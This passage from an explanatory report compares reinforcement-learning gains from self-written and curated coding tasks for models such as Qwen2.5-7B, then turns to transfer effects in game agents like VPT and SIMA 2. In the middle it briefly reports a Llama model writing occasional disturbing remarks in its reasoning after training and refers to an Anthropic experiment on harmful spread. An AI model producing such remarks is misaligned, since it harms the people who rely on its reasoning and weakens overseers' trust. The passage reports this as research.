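| Qwen2.5-7B | Written by the model itself | 27.5 | 38.4 |

Four of the six models trained on curated tasks started from an instruction-trained version that was already much better at mathematics. Among models with the same starting point, the gain was still much larger with self-written tasks (about 15 points) than with curated ones (about 4). But the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B finished only 1.4 points above the instruction-trained version, which had no coding RL of this kind. Some of its gain may therefore have come from learning to use mathematical knowledge it already had.

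Zhao and colleagues also found that their Llama model began to write occasional disturbing remarks in its reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment". They do not report how often this happened, so their observation is much weaker evidence of harmful spread than Anthropic's experiment.

The contrast with games is strongest for programs that play only one. When a game agent has many skills, training on one task can affect the others, as probably happened with VPT's agent in Minecraft. Developers of broad game agents have also borrowed a remedy from language-model training. Google DeepMind, for example, mixed pretraining data into SIMA 2's imitation stage.
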